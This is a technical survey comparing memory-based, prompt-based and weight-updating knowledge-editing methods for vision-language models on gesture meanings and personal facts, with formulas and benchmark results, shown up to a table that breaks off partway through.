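# Stored-example editing versus weight updates for visual meanings and personal facts in vision-language models

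## Visual meanings and personal facts as targets of editing

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can take a photograph from a football match and the question "What is this official signalling?" and generate an answer. Such a model usually has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. The alignment module converts those vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside the question, and the language model generates the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in many editing experiments, the alignment module is a small neural network between the image encoder CLIP and the language model Vicuna. BLIP-2, which is also often used in these experiments, has a lightweight transformer as its alignment module.

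A vision-language model's knowledge is fixed once training ends. Some of it is wrong from the start, some goes out of date, and it doesn't include a particular user's private circumstances. Retraining the whole model for each correction costs too much. Fine-tuning on a handful of corrected facts is cheaper, but Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) warn in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* that it risks overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge.

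Knowledge editing aims to change what a model answers about one piece of knowledge and leave everything else alone. Weight-updating editors, such as fine-tuning, KE and MEND, alter the model's parameters. Stored-example editors keep the correction outside the weights and supply it when a relevant question arrives. SERAC looks edits up in a memory, and IKE writes them into the prompt. Which approach works better may well depend on the kind of knowledge being corrected, but early editing research on vision-language models covered little beyond facts about named things.

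### Entity facts, gestures and pets

The standard way to write down a fact about a named thing is as a triple of subject, relation, and object, such as (Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain). When Messi moves to a new team, the edit replaces only the object, and the triple becomes (Messi, plays for, Inter Miami).

An image adds one step, because the model has to recognise Messi before it can recall his club. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write this as a join between a recognition pair (i, e), an image and the entity in it, and a triple (s, r, o) whose subject is that entity:

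$$(i,e)\times_{e=s}(s,r,o)=(i,r,o)$$

The model can misidentify a person or get a fact about them wrong. It may mistake a picture of the midfielder Mac Allister for one of Messi, which Zhang and colleagues call misrecognition, or it may recognise Messi but name the wrong club, which they call misreading. In both cases, the repair replaces one name with another.

A viewer who understands an assistant referee's offside signal knows how the official makes it, what offence it indicates and how the match resumes. Under the FA's *Laws of the Game & FA Rules*, the referee awards an indirect free kick where the offence occurred. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call this type of knowledge visual semantic knowledge, and for *MMKE-Bench* they collected it from referee signals, traffic signs, facial expressions, animal body language, art styles and several other categories.

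The benchmark also covers personal knowledge. The user-specific items listed in its appendix include pet dogs and cats. Their photographs come from two earlier projects on personalised models, and a language model wrote a text about each animal and its owner. An invented example reads, "The grey cat in this photo is mine. She came from a shelter two winters ago, hides from the vacuum cleaner and gets her tablet with the evening meal."

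The Messi triple is easy to edit because it has a subject word. "Messi" appears in the question, in the correction and in everything the model learned about him, so an editor can rely on that word to identify the fact. Neither the gesture nor the cat has a word that works this way. Du and colleagues point out that text about an entity needs such a reference, whereas text about a gesture can say just "the man", since the meaning is in the pose and anybody can strike it. The cat may have a name, but the model hasn't learned it, and the owner is likely to ask about "my cat" or "the cat in this picture" anyway.

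The triple also has a single answer to replace. The description of the offside signal and the paragraph about the cat each contain several statements that depend on one another. If an edit changes the restart, it is not obvious which other statements should change too.

For testing, it is partly right to treat a description as a set of triples, with (offside, restart position, place of the offence) as good a triple as Messi's. The question-writing instructions that Du and colleagues print, which concern entities, require answers of one or two words, and their gesture examples have equally short answers. So although the edit is a paragraph, the test is a series of short factual questions. Treating the description as triples is less justified for the edit itself, because the editing method has to incorporate the whole paragraph before anyone knows which of its statements a user will ask about.

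### An image with a description

To cover all three kinds of knowledge in one format, Du and colleagues represent a piece of knowledge as

$$k=(i,d)$$

where i is an image and d a description in ordinary language. An edit turns k into

$$k_e=(i_e,d_e)$$

The edit for the offside signal changes both the image and the description. The new image shows an assistant referee signalling a substitution. The new description matches that pose and moves the restart from the position of the foul to the penalty spot. After the edit, the model should treat the substitution signal as offside and place the restart on the penalty spot. The new information is deliberately false, so a model that gives this answer must have got it from the edit, since nothing in its training would have suggested it.

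For the cat, the image and description stay as they are, and k_e = (i, d). A general-purpose model has learned nothing about this cat's tablets, so the fact only has to be added, whereas a gesture edit has to replace a meaning the model may already have learned. Du and colleagues therefore call the gesture change knowledge editing and the personal one knowledge insertion. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, because their personal items also include favourite singers and old universities. The model may have learned a good deal about the singer and lack only the connection to the user.

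### Four measures of an edit

Four measures recur throughout this literature. The formulas below restate those of Du and colleagues as plain averages, where M is the original model and M′ is the edited one. SERAC and IKE leave the original weights unchanged, so for them M′ means the whole system, including the stored edit. The symbol 𝟏{·} equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each formula sums these values over a set of test questions Q and divides by |Q|, the number of questions.

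**Reliability** is how often the edited model gives the new answer to questions about the edit itself:

$$\text{Rel}=\frac{1}{|Q_{rel}|}\sum_{(i_e,q,a)\in Q_{rel}}\mathbf{1}\{M'(i_e,q)=a\}$$

Here i_e is the edited image, q is a question and a is the answer that the edit calls for. For example, the question might be "Where does play restart after the signal that the official in the image is making?", and the right answer after the edit is the penalty spot. Du and colleagues separately score a text version of the question, which names offside and needs no image. The formula is stricter than their published scores, which measure accuracy by token, the word fragments a language model writes in. A partly right answer therefore earns partial credit, so a reliability of 60 does not mean that 60 edits in 100 produced the complete answer.

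**Generalization** is how often the new answer holds for another image or wording of the same thing:

$$\text{Gen}=\frac{1}{|Q_{gen}|}\sum_{(i_g,q,a)\in Q_{gen}}\mathbf{1}\{M'(i_g,q)=a\}$$

The question and answer stay the same, and only the photograph changes, from i_e to i_g, which might show another official making the same signal in another stadium. Du and colleagues do not test rewording because, they say, it does not suit free-form descriptions. Cheng and colleagues, who wrote the first version of this measure for images, test both rewording and new images, but they compare the edited model's answer on the new input with its answer on the original input. By their formula, a model that ignored the edit and gave the same wrong answer twice would count as a success. The later version avoids this problem by using a fixed target answer.

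**Locality** is how far answers to unrelated questions stay the same after the edit:

$$\text{Loc}=\frac{1}{|Q_{loc}|}\sum_{(i_l,q)\in Q_{loc}}\mathbf{1}\{M'(i_l,q)=M(i_l,q)\}$$

The image i_l and the question q are unrelated to the edit, and the formula contains no correct answer. *ComprehendEdit* (2024), a later benchmark paper, points out that locality measures whether the output stays constant, and that the original output may have been wrong. An editor that did nothing would score 100% on locality, so locality should always be read together with reliability.

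The most important check after the offside edit is whether the model still recognizes the corner-kick signal, but the benchmark does not include it. Du and colleagues took their locality questions from an earlier benchmark, so after a gesture edit they test only general-knowledge questions without an image and questions about pictures of entities. The score would not reflect damage to related gestures.

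**Portability** is how often the model can use the edited knowledge in a further question that depends on it:

$$\text{Port}=\frac{1}{|Q_{port}|}\sum_{(i_p,q,a)\in Q_{port}}\mathbf{1}\{M'(i_p,q)=a\}$$

where i_p is the image that accompanies the further question.

*VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) extended this measure to vision-language models. In its example, an edit makes a model label a picture of Messi as Ronaldo. The edited model should then also give Saudi Arabia, not the USA, as the country where the man in the picture plays. The test can also chain several facts, with the object of each as the subject of the next.

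Portability questions for gesture edits are of a different kind. Du and colleagues put two pictures side by side, one with the offside signal and one with the corner-kick signal, and ask what colour top the referee signalling offside is wearing. The model must use the edited meaning of the pose to find the right referee and then identify the colour, but it does not have to reason from the new rule. A question closer to the Ronaldo example would be whether the restart now takes place inside the penalty area, which follows from the penalty spot's position. Portability scores for gestures and entities therefore measure rather different abilities, and a gap between them is weak evidence about which knowledge is harder to reason with.

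### One edit or many

Experimenters can take the four measures after a single edit or a long series of edits. In single editing, the experimenter applies one edit, tests the model immediately, and restores the original model before the next edit. In sequential editing, the edits accumulate in the same model, and the experimenter tests earlier edits after making later ones. Du and colleagues test the first edit after a set number of others and call that number the gap. For personal knowledge, they count the gap in users, each with at most nine items.

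Making a single edit is easier than making a series of them. Huang and colleagues attribute the very high reliability in their results largely to single editing, because a weight-updating editor has only one new fact to fit and a memory-based editor has only one item to retrieve. Cheng and colleagues originally tested only single edits. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration* (2024) extended those tests to series of 10 and 20 edits, which is still few for a deployed assistant that collects corrections every day.

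### The first benchmarks

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues released MMEdit, the first benchmark for editing vision-language models. They collected visual questions and captioning tasks on which BLIP-2 had done poorly and used the correct answers as edit targets. One edit, for example, corrects "ladder" to "barrier". The test set has 2,093 questions and 1,000 captions. To test generalization, they used Stable Diffusion to generate new images from captions. MEND reached 99.4% reliability when editing BLIP-2's language component but only 65.2% when editing its vision component.

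Three more benchmarks followed in 2024, each addressing something MMEdit left out. Li, Du and colleagues (2024) objected in *MIKE* that the knowledge in MMEdit was too coarse, because a model could pass while describing President Biden arriving at the White House as an old man with white hair arriving at a building. They assembled 1,103 specific entities that the tested models did not already recognise, with at least five images of each. The edited model had to name the entity, write a caption that included the name, and determine whether the entity appeared in a crowded scene. They also tested edits that used two to four images of an entity instead of one.

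Huang and colleagues disliked the synthetic pictures because their content could drift from the originals. VLKEB uses only real photographs, 18,434 of them for 8,174 edits, each tied to an entity in a knowledge graph, a database of triples. The graph supplied the connected facts for the portability questions. Huang and colleagues also made the locality test harder by choosing unrelated images that look similar to the edited ones.

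MC-MKE addressed a flaw in the other benchmarks, which can count an edit as successful even if it corrects an answer by introducing a false fact. Suppose a model misidentifies Messi as Mac Allister and therefore answers that the man in the picture plays for Liverpool. An editor could correct that answer by changing the model's stored fact about Mac Allister's club to Inter Miami, which is false. Zhang and colleagues therefore edited recognition and textual facts separately and added a consistency measure, which checks whether the two agree after the edit. When they fine-tuned the language component of InstructBLIP to identify a different entity in an image, the model gave the new name 98.48% of the time. When asked for a fact about the entity in the image, it gave the answer that fits the new name only 9.09% of the time.

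MMEdit uses short answers, and the other three use triples or entity names that fit into triples. None includes an edit that gives a gesture a new rule or records a user's description of a pet. By 2024, scores on their simpler measures were also nearing the maximum. On VLKEB, plain fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5's language component scored 99.59% on reliability, 99.43% on generalization to new wording and 99.31% on generalization to new images. Du and colleagues cite this near-perfect performance as a reason to build a harder benchmark, although the 95.48% they quote for new images is VLKEB's figure for another model, Qwen-VL.

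The same fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 scored 29.24% on image locality and 30.23% on portability. VLKEB was close to solved as a test of whether a model can repeat a correction, but far from solved as a test of whether the correction leaves unrelated answers unchanged or helps the model answer related questions. Teaching a model a gesture with a rule attached requires both locality and portability.

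## How each editor stores and applies a change

Suppose the owner of the grey cat makes two edits to one assistant: the false offside rule, with its photograph of the substitution signal and its restart on the penalty spot, and the paragraph about the cat, who gets her tablet with the evening meal. Later the owner asks about another official making the same signal, about the cat's tablets, and about the capital of Peru. For each question, an editor must determine whether an edit applies and what answer follows from it. SERAC uses a separate network for each decision. IKE leaves both to the language model, and in weight-updating editors the changed layer's computation determines both.

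### SERAC: a memory with a gate

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, designed SERAC for text-only language models. SERAC adds three parts to a base model without changing its weights. One of these, the edit memory, is a list of texts. An entry may be a question with its new answer, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", or a plain statement of how the model should behave, so in principle the whole paragraph about the cat could be stored unchanged. Each edit adds an entry to the list.

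When a question x′ arrives, the second part, a scope classifier g_φ, compares it with every entry z_e and outputs the probability that the question falls within that entry's scope. SERAC takes the entry with the highest probability and follows this rule:

$$z^*=\arg\max_{z\in Z} g_\phi(z,x'),\qquad \text{SERAC}(x')=\begin{cases} h_\psi(z^*,x') & \text{if } g_\phi(z^*,x')\ge 0.5\\ f_{base}(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

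Here Z is the set of stored entries, z* is the one with the highest score, and f_base is the base model. The third part, h_ψ, is the counterfactual model, a second language model (often a smaller one) that generates the answer from the chosen entry and the question. Suppose the question about the other official scores 0.93 against the offside entry and 0.02 against the cat entry. The counterfactual model then answers it using the offside entry. The question about Peru scores below 0.5 against both entries, so it goes to the base model, whose answer is unaffected by the edits.

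The rule lets SERAC use only one entry at a time. Mitchell and colleagues chose this to reduce interference between edits, but it means SERAC can't combine entries. If the owner stores information about the tablets in one entry and the time of the evening meal in another, SERAC can't use both to work out when the next tablet is due.

Both networks need training before the first edit. Mitchell and colleagues train them separately on a collection of sample edits. Each sample comes with questions inside its scope, x_in, whose right answer is y_in, and questions outside it, x_out. The two losses are

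$$\ell(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log g_\phi(z_e,x_{in})+\log\left(1-g_\phi(z_e,x_{out})\right)\right]$$

$$\ell(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\psi(y_{in}\mid z_e,x_{in})\right]$$

Minimising the first loss pushes the classifier's output towards 1 inside the scope and towards 0 outside it. Minimising the second loss makes the right answer more probable when the relevant entry accompanies the question. The sample edits presumably need to resemble the edits users will make, and few sample edits are available for gestures. Du and colleagues set aside 214 pieces of visual semantic knowledge and 331 pieces of personal knowledge for editors that need training, whereas Huang and colleagues provide 5,000 training edits about entities.

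If the classifier misses a question that belongs to the offside entry, the base model answers with the old rule, so reliability falls while locality stays high. The opposite mistake is to send a question about the corner-kick signal to the counterfactual model, which was trained only on questions that the accompanying entry helps to answer. Mitchell and colleagues measured both networks on QA-hard, a text benchmark with questions that follow logically from an edit and others that only resemble it. On the hard questions inside the scope, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7%, so most of the lost edits were questions the classifier missed. On the hard questions outside the scope, the counterfactual model's accuracy was 4.2%, so a question sent to it by mistake nearly always gets a wrong answer.

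The counterfactual model can also fail when the classifier has retrieved the right entry. It may be too weak to infer that a restart on the penalty spot takes place inside the penalty area, or it may fail to use the entry at all. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether the base model could replace the counterfactual model by keeping the classifier and giving the retrieved entry to the base model. The share of successful edits on QA-hard fell from 0.913 to 0.278. The base model was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, which they had fine-tuned to answer questions but not to use edits. A current instruction-following model would probably use a retrieved entry much better, so the experiment is weak evidence for keeping a separate counterfactual model today.

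When Huang and colleagues applied SERAC to images, they trained its classifier from BERT, a text-only model. Their image-locality questions were worded similarly to the edits, so the classifier sent them to the counterfactual model. With LLaVA-1.5, SERAC scored 99.98% on text locality but 1.91% on image locality.

For gestures, more training of the same classifier can't fix this, because the classifier reads only the text of the question. "Where does play restart after the signal that the official in the image is making?" has the same wording whether the photograph shows the edited signal or the one for a corner kick, so the classifier must give both cases the same score. "When does the cat in this photo get her tablet?" has the same problem, because it could be asked about any cat.

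Huang and colleagues used the language model inside each vision-language model as the counterfactual model. If that language model runs without the image vectors, it can output "the penalty spot" from the entry but can't answer the portability questions for gestures, which ask about the colour of the official's top.

### MSCKE: adding the image to the gate

MSCKE (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models*) keeps SERAC's layout but replaces the text-only classifier with one that also takes the image as input. Each memory entry holds an image i_e, a question t_e and a new answer y_e. For the offside edit, these would be the photograph of the substitution signal, the question about the restart and the new answer, "the penalty spot".

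The classifier uses CLIP to turn the entry's image and text into vectors in a shared space, and does the same for the incoming image and question. An attention step then picks out the portions of each image that are relevant to its text and fuses the two into a single vector, z_e for the entry and z_test for the question. The similarity of the fused vectors decides the route:

$$\rho=\max_k \mathrm{Sim}(z_e^k,z_{test}),\qquad y_{test}=\begin{cases} f_{base}(i_{test},t_{test}) & \rho<0.5\\ f_{cfr}(t_e,y_e,i_{test},t_{test}) & \rho\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

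Zeng and colleagues' published formula selects the entry with the minimum score, but they describe selecting the most similar entry, so they must mean the maximum. The training loss has the same form as SERAC's first loss.

The counterfactual model f_cfr receives the test photograph, which fixes one weakness of a text-only substitute, but it doesn't receive the photograph from the edit. So if the classifier mistakes a neighbour's grey cat for the owner's, no later step can compare the two cats and catch the error.

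Zeng and colleagues included the attention step so that they could edit one thing in a photograph and leave the rest alone. In one of their test items, the edited fact is that a fire hydrant is red. The edit should affect the answer to whether the hydrant is the same colour as Christmas, but not the answer to how many colours are on a nearby traffic cone. Both questions are about the same photograph, so comparing whole images would not separate them.

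The supplement to the conference version, *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2025), compares the two gates on MMEdit. With BLIP-2 as the base model, image locality rises from 2.91% under SERAC to 98.08% under MSCKE. Reliability is almost the same, at 99.90% and 99.80%, while generalization to new wording falls from 99.90% to 95.60%.

Those figures overstate how well the new classifier works, because MMEdit takes its unrelated image questions from a different dataset, which makes them fairly easy to tell apart from the edits. On the harder test, which asks several questions about one photograph, the classifier's accuracy is only 64.73% according to the supplement, and a larger CLIP encoder raises it to just 64.85%. Telling offside from corner kick seems closer to the harder test, since the question is the same and the two officials wear similar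 kit.

The supplement also reports a combined score for LLaVA-NeXT, which averages correct answers inside the edit's scope with unchanged answers outside it for the same photograph. SERAC scores 31.42, MSCKE scores 52.23, and MEND, which updates weights and has no gate, scores 65.43. Putting the MSCKE classifier in front of a MEND-edited model raises the score only slightly, to 67.86. Reading the image helps a memory-based editor, but here it was not enough to match a weight update.

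### IKE: the edit as part of the prompt

IKE, introduced in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023), writes the new fact into the prompt before the question and has no gate. It puts demonstrations before the new fact, which are worked examples of how other edits should affect other questions. Each demonstration has a line beginning "New Fact:" and then a line beginning "Prompt:" that ends with the appropriate answer.

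Zheng and colleagues use three kinds of demonstration, which they illustrate with an edit that changes what the musician Sylvano Bussotti plays from opera to jazz. A copy demonstration repeats the new fact word for word. An update demonstration rephrases it ("Sylvano Bussotti performs jazz"). A retain demonstration follows the new fact with a statement about another musician, Fritz Kreisler, which the edit leaves unchanged. They use 32 demonstrations, of which 4 are copies, 12 are updates and 16 are retains. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its prompts from the same three kinds.

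The demonstrations come from a corpus of earlier edits. A sentence encoder turns the new fact, with its old and new answers, into a vector, and IKE retrieves the corpus edits whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. IKE places the closest match last, next to the real edit. For the offside edit, a good retain demonstration might pair a new meaning for one traffic sign with a question about another sign, answered with that other sign's ordinary meaning.

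Retrieval here selects the examples. It doesn't decide whether the edit applies, as SERAC's classifier does. The language model has to infer that from the prompt, and the ablations of Zheng and colleagues indicate that the retain demonstrations do most of the teaching. They tested GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and counted how often it gave the appropriate answer a higher probability than the competing one:

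| Prompt | Reworded questions about the edit | Questions about neighbouring facts |
|---|---:|---:|
| New fact only, no demonstrations | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| Full IKE prompt | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Without copy demonstrations | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| Without update demonstrations | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Without retain demonstrations | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| Randomly chosen demonstrations | 95.8 | 45.0 |

Without retain demonstrations, the model applies the new fact almost everywhere. With badly matched ones it does only somewhat better, so the corpus has to contain edits similar to the new one. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a case in which IKE failed even on the original question, probably because its retain demonstrations mixed facts about languages into an edit about a location. A learned retriever that chose only location facts got the answer right. An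 assistant with a few hundred sample gestures in its corpus could easily have the same problem.

The tests above use one-sentence facts, which are much simpler than a description of a signal. Zheng and colleagues also tested 100 cases with longer passages adapted from Wikipedia. IKE scored 75 on questions about the edit and 73 on neighbouring facts, compared with 65 and 64 when the model got the passage without demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore still help with free text, though IKE edits it less reliably than one-sentence facts.

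Cheng and colleagues applied IKE to vision-language models. Their formula for the prompt contains a text question, a new answer and the demonstrations. It has no term for an image, although their definition of the editing task includes one. Huang and colleagues also describe what IKE adds as the text of the edit. The demonstrations therefore seem to be text only, which would make the test photograph the only image the model receives, but neither description explicitly rules out images in the demonstrations.

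If that reading is right, the model can use the offside description by comparing its account of how the official holds the flag with the pose in the test photograph. But "The grey cat in this photo is mine" refers to a photograph that is no longer there. With only the test photograph to look at, the model could mistake any grey cat in it for the user's.

Huang and colleagues state that IKE always builds its examples and places the edit before the test question, even when the question is unrelated to the edit. For example, a question about Peru would follow a passage about penalty spots. They attribute the low locality they found to this. For LLaVA-1.5, locality was 68.65% on text questions and 14.25% on image questions.

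That practice was a choice made for the experiment, and editing through the prompt doesn't require it. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping edits in an external memory, retrieving the relevant one for each question, and using the unedited model when none is relevant. Such a system would combine SERAC's gate with IKE's prompt, and only the questions that need an edit would get the long prompt. IKE's locality scores on the image benchmarks therefore describe an editor with no gate, and they shouldn't count against every stored-example editor.

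### Fine-tuning, KE and MEND

The simplest weight-updating editor is ordinary fine-tuning. The experimenter shows the model the edit image and question and adjusts some of the weights to make the new answer more probable. With i_e, x_e and y_e for image, question and new answer, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_\theta(y_e\mid i_e,x_e)$$

and each training step moves the chosen weights a little against its gradient. Cheng and colleagues change either the 31st decoder layer of BLIP-2's language model, which is its last, or the Q-Former, which is BLIP-2's alignment module. Du and colleagues make the same choice between the last language layer and the alignment module.

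Questions without an image bypass the alignment module, so tuning it can't change the model's answers to them. Cheng and colleagues accordingly measured 100% text locality. For the same reason, an edit made this way doesn't carry over to text-only questions. The model may say "the penalty spot" when it sees the signal, yet still give the old rule when asked in text where play restarts after offside.

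A little algebra explains why fine-tuning spills over to other questions. Suppose the edited layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and let u be the vector that enters the layer at one position while the model processes the edit. The gradient there is δuᵀ, where δ measures how the loss would respond to a change in the layer's output. After one step of size η, a later input h produces

$$W'h=Wh-\eta\,\delta\,(u^\top h)$$

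The disturbance to the later question is proportional to uᵀh, the overlap between that question's vector and the edit's, and this overlap alone sets the edit's scope. A question about a second official making the same signal probably has a large overlap with the edit, as the edit requires, but one about an official signalling a corner kick in the same stadium may overlap nearly as much. The loss does not penalise a change to the corner-kick answer.

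KE and MEND use training to correct this. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021) introduced KE (KnowledgeEditor), a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs a change to another network's weights. KE is trained to make the edited model give the new answer, under the constraint that its other predictions stay the same. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, a recurrent network reads the question, the old answer and the new answer. In the cat example, the old answer is whatever the model would have guessed about her tablets.

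Predicting every weight separately would require an enormous hypernetwork. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), KE instead predicts a rank-1 mask over the gradient, that is, a grid of multipliers built from two vectors a and b. Leaving out KE's scale and offset terms, the change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W=(ab^\top)\odot\nabla_W L$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The mask can strengthen the gradient in some places and suppress it in others.

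MEND, which *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced, transforms the gradient itself. A matrix with d rows and d columns has d² entries, or 100 million when d is 10,000, and a network that maps one such matrix to another would be impossibly large. But the gradient at each position is δuᵀ, so the two vectors u and δ already contain all of it. MEND feeds them to a small editor network g and builds the update from the two vectors that come out:

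$$(\tilde u_i,\tilde\delta_i)=g(u_i,\delta_i),\qquad \tilde W=W-\alpha\sum_i\tilde\delta_i\tilde u_i^\top$$

The sum runs over the positions in the edit, and α is a learned step size. *HiEdit* (2026), a later editor of the same family, describes the saving as mapping d numbers to d numbers instead of d² to d². Layers whose matrices have the same shape can share an editor network, with a separate scale and offset for each layer.

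*PropMEND* (2025) describes training as a loop. The experimenter computes the gradient for a sample edit, passes it through the editor network and applies the result to the model. The training data also include a related question, which should get the new answer, and an unrelated one, which should get the same answer as before. The experimenter then adjusts the editor network's weights to improve both results. In terms of the earlier formula, the network learns to replace u with a vector that overlaps with rewordings of the edit and little else.

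This amounts to a scope classifier inside the layer, and it works well on entities. Huang and colleagues applied MEND to the last layers of the language model in LLaVA-1.5 and measured 90.14% image locality, compared with 15.25% for KE on the same test. They suggest that KE may have scored lower partly because it relies on a text condition as well as the gradient. As with SERAC, though, the editor can only learn the boundaries that its training examples illustrate. If the unrelated questions in training are about entities and general knowledge, the editor has not been trained to change the meaning of offside without also changing that of corner kick.

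Free text is also difficult for standard MEND because the gradient comes from a single input-output pair, such as a question and its answer. The owner could edit in the question "When does the cat get her tablet?" with the answer "With the evening meal", but that pair provides no gradient for the shelter or the vacuum cleaner. *PropMEND* describes the structure of these training losses as a major limitation of MEND and changes it. KE and MEND also learn their corrections for one particular base model, whereas the same trained SERAC editor worked on several sizes of T5. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* warns that MEND gradually deteriorates as edits accumulate and the weights drift away from that base model.

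### ROME and the missing subject word

ROME is among the best-known weight-updating editors for text, and it's absent from the image experiments so far. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) classes it as a locate-then-edit method. ROME treats one feed-forward layer of the language model as a memory that maps keys to values. To move Messi to Inter Miami, it reads the vector that the layer receives at the name "Messi" and uses it as the key k. It then searches for a value v that makes the model produce "Inter Miami", and changes the weights as little as it can while ensuring that

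$$\hat W k=v$$

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that ROME's update in GPT-J goes into layer 5 and that the search for v takes 20 optimisation steps. The paper also introduced ROME's successor, MEMIT, which spreads many such updates over several layers. Later variants refine the update but still take their key from the subject's representation.

A question about the offside signal in a photograph has no subject word from which to read a key. The pose reaches the language model as many image vectors, and no single vector represents the signal the way a name represents Messi. An editor could use the word "offside" as the subject and change the rule for text questions, but the model would still have to connect the new pose to that word. With "my cat" as the subject, the edit would attach to a phrase that every cat owner uses. Some personalised assistants avoid this problem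 by training an embedding to serve as the cat's name.

The other obstacle is that ROME installs one association at a time, so it can't take a whole paragraph as a single edit. *EVEDIT* (2024), which studies edits that describe events in text, had to break each description into triples to apply editors of this kind. These editors improved factual consistency only slightly and made the model's writing significantly less natural. An in-context editor needs no such conversion. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) mentions this flexibility when choosing an in-context editor over MEMIT.

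### Removing an edit

An owner whose cat has died may want to remove the stored fact about its tablets. With SERAC, deleting that entry is enough. The remaining entries work as before because the memory doesn't depend on the order in which they were added, and with an empty memory SERAC returns exactly the base model's answers. With IKE, the next prompt omits the paragraph about the tablets.

A weight update leaves no separate entry to delete. Someone who saved the update can subtract it, which restores the previous weights exactly if no other edit followed. But if the offside edit came after the cat edit, its gradient was computed from weights that the cat edit had already changed, so subtracting the cat update leaves a different model from one that never learned about the cat. Restoring a copy of the weights from before the cat edit removes that edit completely, but it also removes every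 later edit, and those have to be applied again.

| Editor | Where the edit lives | What decides its scope | What needs training beforehand | What happens on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Text entry in a memory | Text classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | Classifier and counterfactual model | The entry disappears and the others keep working |
| MSCKE | Image, question and answer in a memory | Classifier that reads image and text, with a threshold of 0.5 | Classifier and, in the standard version, counterfactual model | Same as SERAC |
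| IKE | Text in the prompt | The language model, with retain demonstrations as a guide | Nothing, but it needs a corpus of sample edits and a ready-made sentence encoder | The next prompt omits the text |
| Fine-tuning | Last language layer or alignment module | Overlap between the edit's vectors and those of later questions | Nothing | Restore saved weights and reapply later edits |
| KE | Shift in selected language-model weights | Learned mask over the gradient | Hypernetwork for that base model | Subtract the saved shift (exact only for the latest edit) or restore saved weights |
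| MEND | Low-rank change to the last language layers | Overlap with the transformed vectors | Editor networks for that base model | Same as KE |
| ROME (text only) | Rank-1 change to one feed-forward layer | Match with the subject's key | Nothing, but it needs statistics on the layer's usual inputs | Same as KE |

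## Benchmark results for edits to gestures, rules and user facts

MMKE-Bench, the source of the offside edit, is also the main direct comparison of these editors on gestures and personal facts. Du and colleagues tested fine-tuning, KE, MEND, SERAC and IKE on the same items and concluded that IKE reproduces edits best, that SERAC and MEND disturb unrelated answers least, and that no editor leads on every measure. Their tables support the conclusion about IKE, but also suggest that SERAC mostly didn't apply the edits, so its high locality may only reflect how little it changed the model's answers.

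### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark has 2,940 pieces of knowledge and 8,363 images. Du and colleagues use about 40% of the items to train the editors that need training and test on the rest.

| Kind of knowledge | Fine-grained types | Training items | Test items | Images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entities | 76 | 636 | 955 | 3,534 |
| Visual semantics | 65 | 214 | 293 | 3,201 |
| User facts | 34 | 331 | 511 | 1,628 |

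The items on visual semantics fall into 14 categories. Referee gestures (from sports including football and fencing), traffic police signals and traffic signs all carry rules, as the offside signal does. Textures, colours, shapes and layouts have a name and a definition but hardly a rule. The remaining categories are everyday gestures, human actions, emotions, animal body language, relationships between objects, social actions and art styles. Du and colleagues publish one score for all 14, so their results don't show how well any editor handles referee signals. Separate scores would be noisy anyway, because the 293 test items are spread over 65 types. If each item counted as simply right or wrong, even a combined score near 50% would have a standard error of about 3 points, so small gaps between editors on visual semantics are weak evidence of a real difference.

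User facts cover nine categories: pets, personal items such as cups and plush toys, actors, singers, cartoon characters, companies, universities, sports clubs and other organisations. For each item, Du and colleagues picked a relationship, such as "interned at" or "owned", from a fixed list and had a language model invent the user's experiences, so none of these facts came from real users.

To build a gesture edit, the researchers replaced the image with a random one of the same type and had a language model rewrite the rule. Their published instructions for this step, which use entities as examples, require a consistent description. For instance, if a competition moves from every year to every two years, its winner must also change every two years. People then checked the questions and corrected wrong answers.

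Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, object to false edits of this kind because they can be logically inconsistent. If an edit relabels pictures of a nadaswaram, an Indian wind instrument, as "oboe", the right answer for a picture of a real oboe is no longer defined. Similarly, once the offside edit makes the substitution signal mean offside, it is unclear what the old offside pose should mean or how an official should signal a substitution. MMKE-Bench doesn't test either question, so handling them sensibly doesn't improve an editor's score.

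Du and colleagues tested three models from 2023: BLIP-2, which uses the language model OPT, and MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, which use Vicuna. They used two versions of fine-tuning. FT-LLM changes the last layer of the language model, and FT-Alignment changes the alignment module.

### How far IKE leads

These are the single-edit results for LLaVA-1.5, in per cent:

| Knowledge | Editor | Text reliability | Image reliability | Image generalization | Portability | Text locality | Image locality |
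|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entities | FT-LLM | 53.9 | 49.5 | 49.3 | 41.2 | 77.7 | 17.6 |
| | FT-Alignment | 35.7 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 9.2 |
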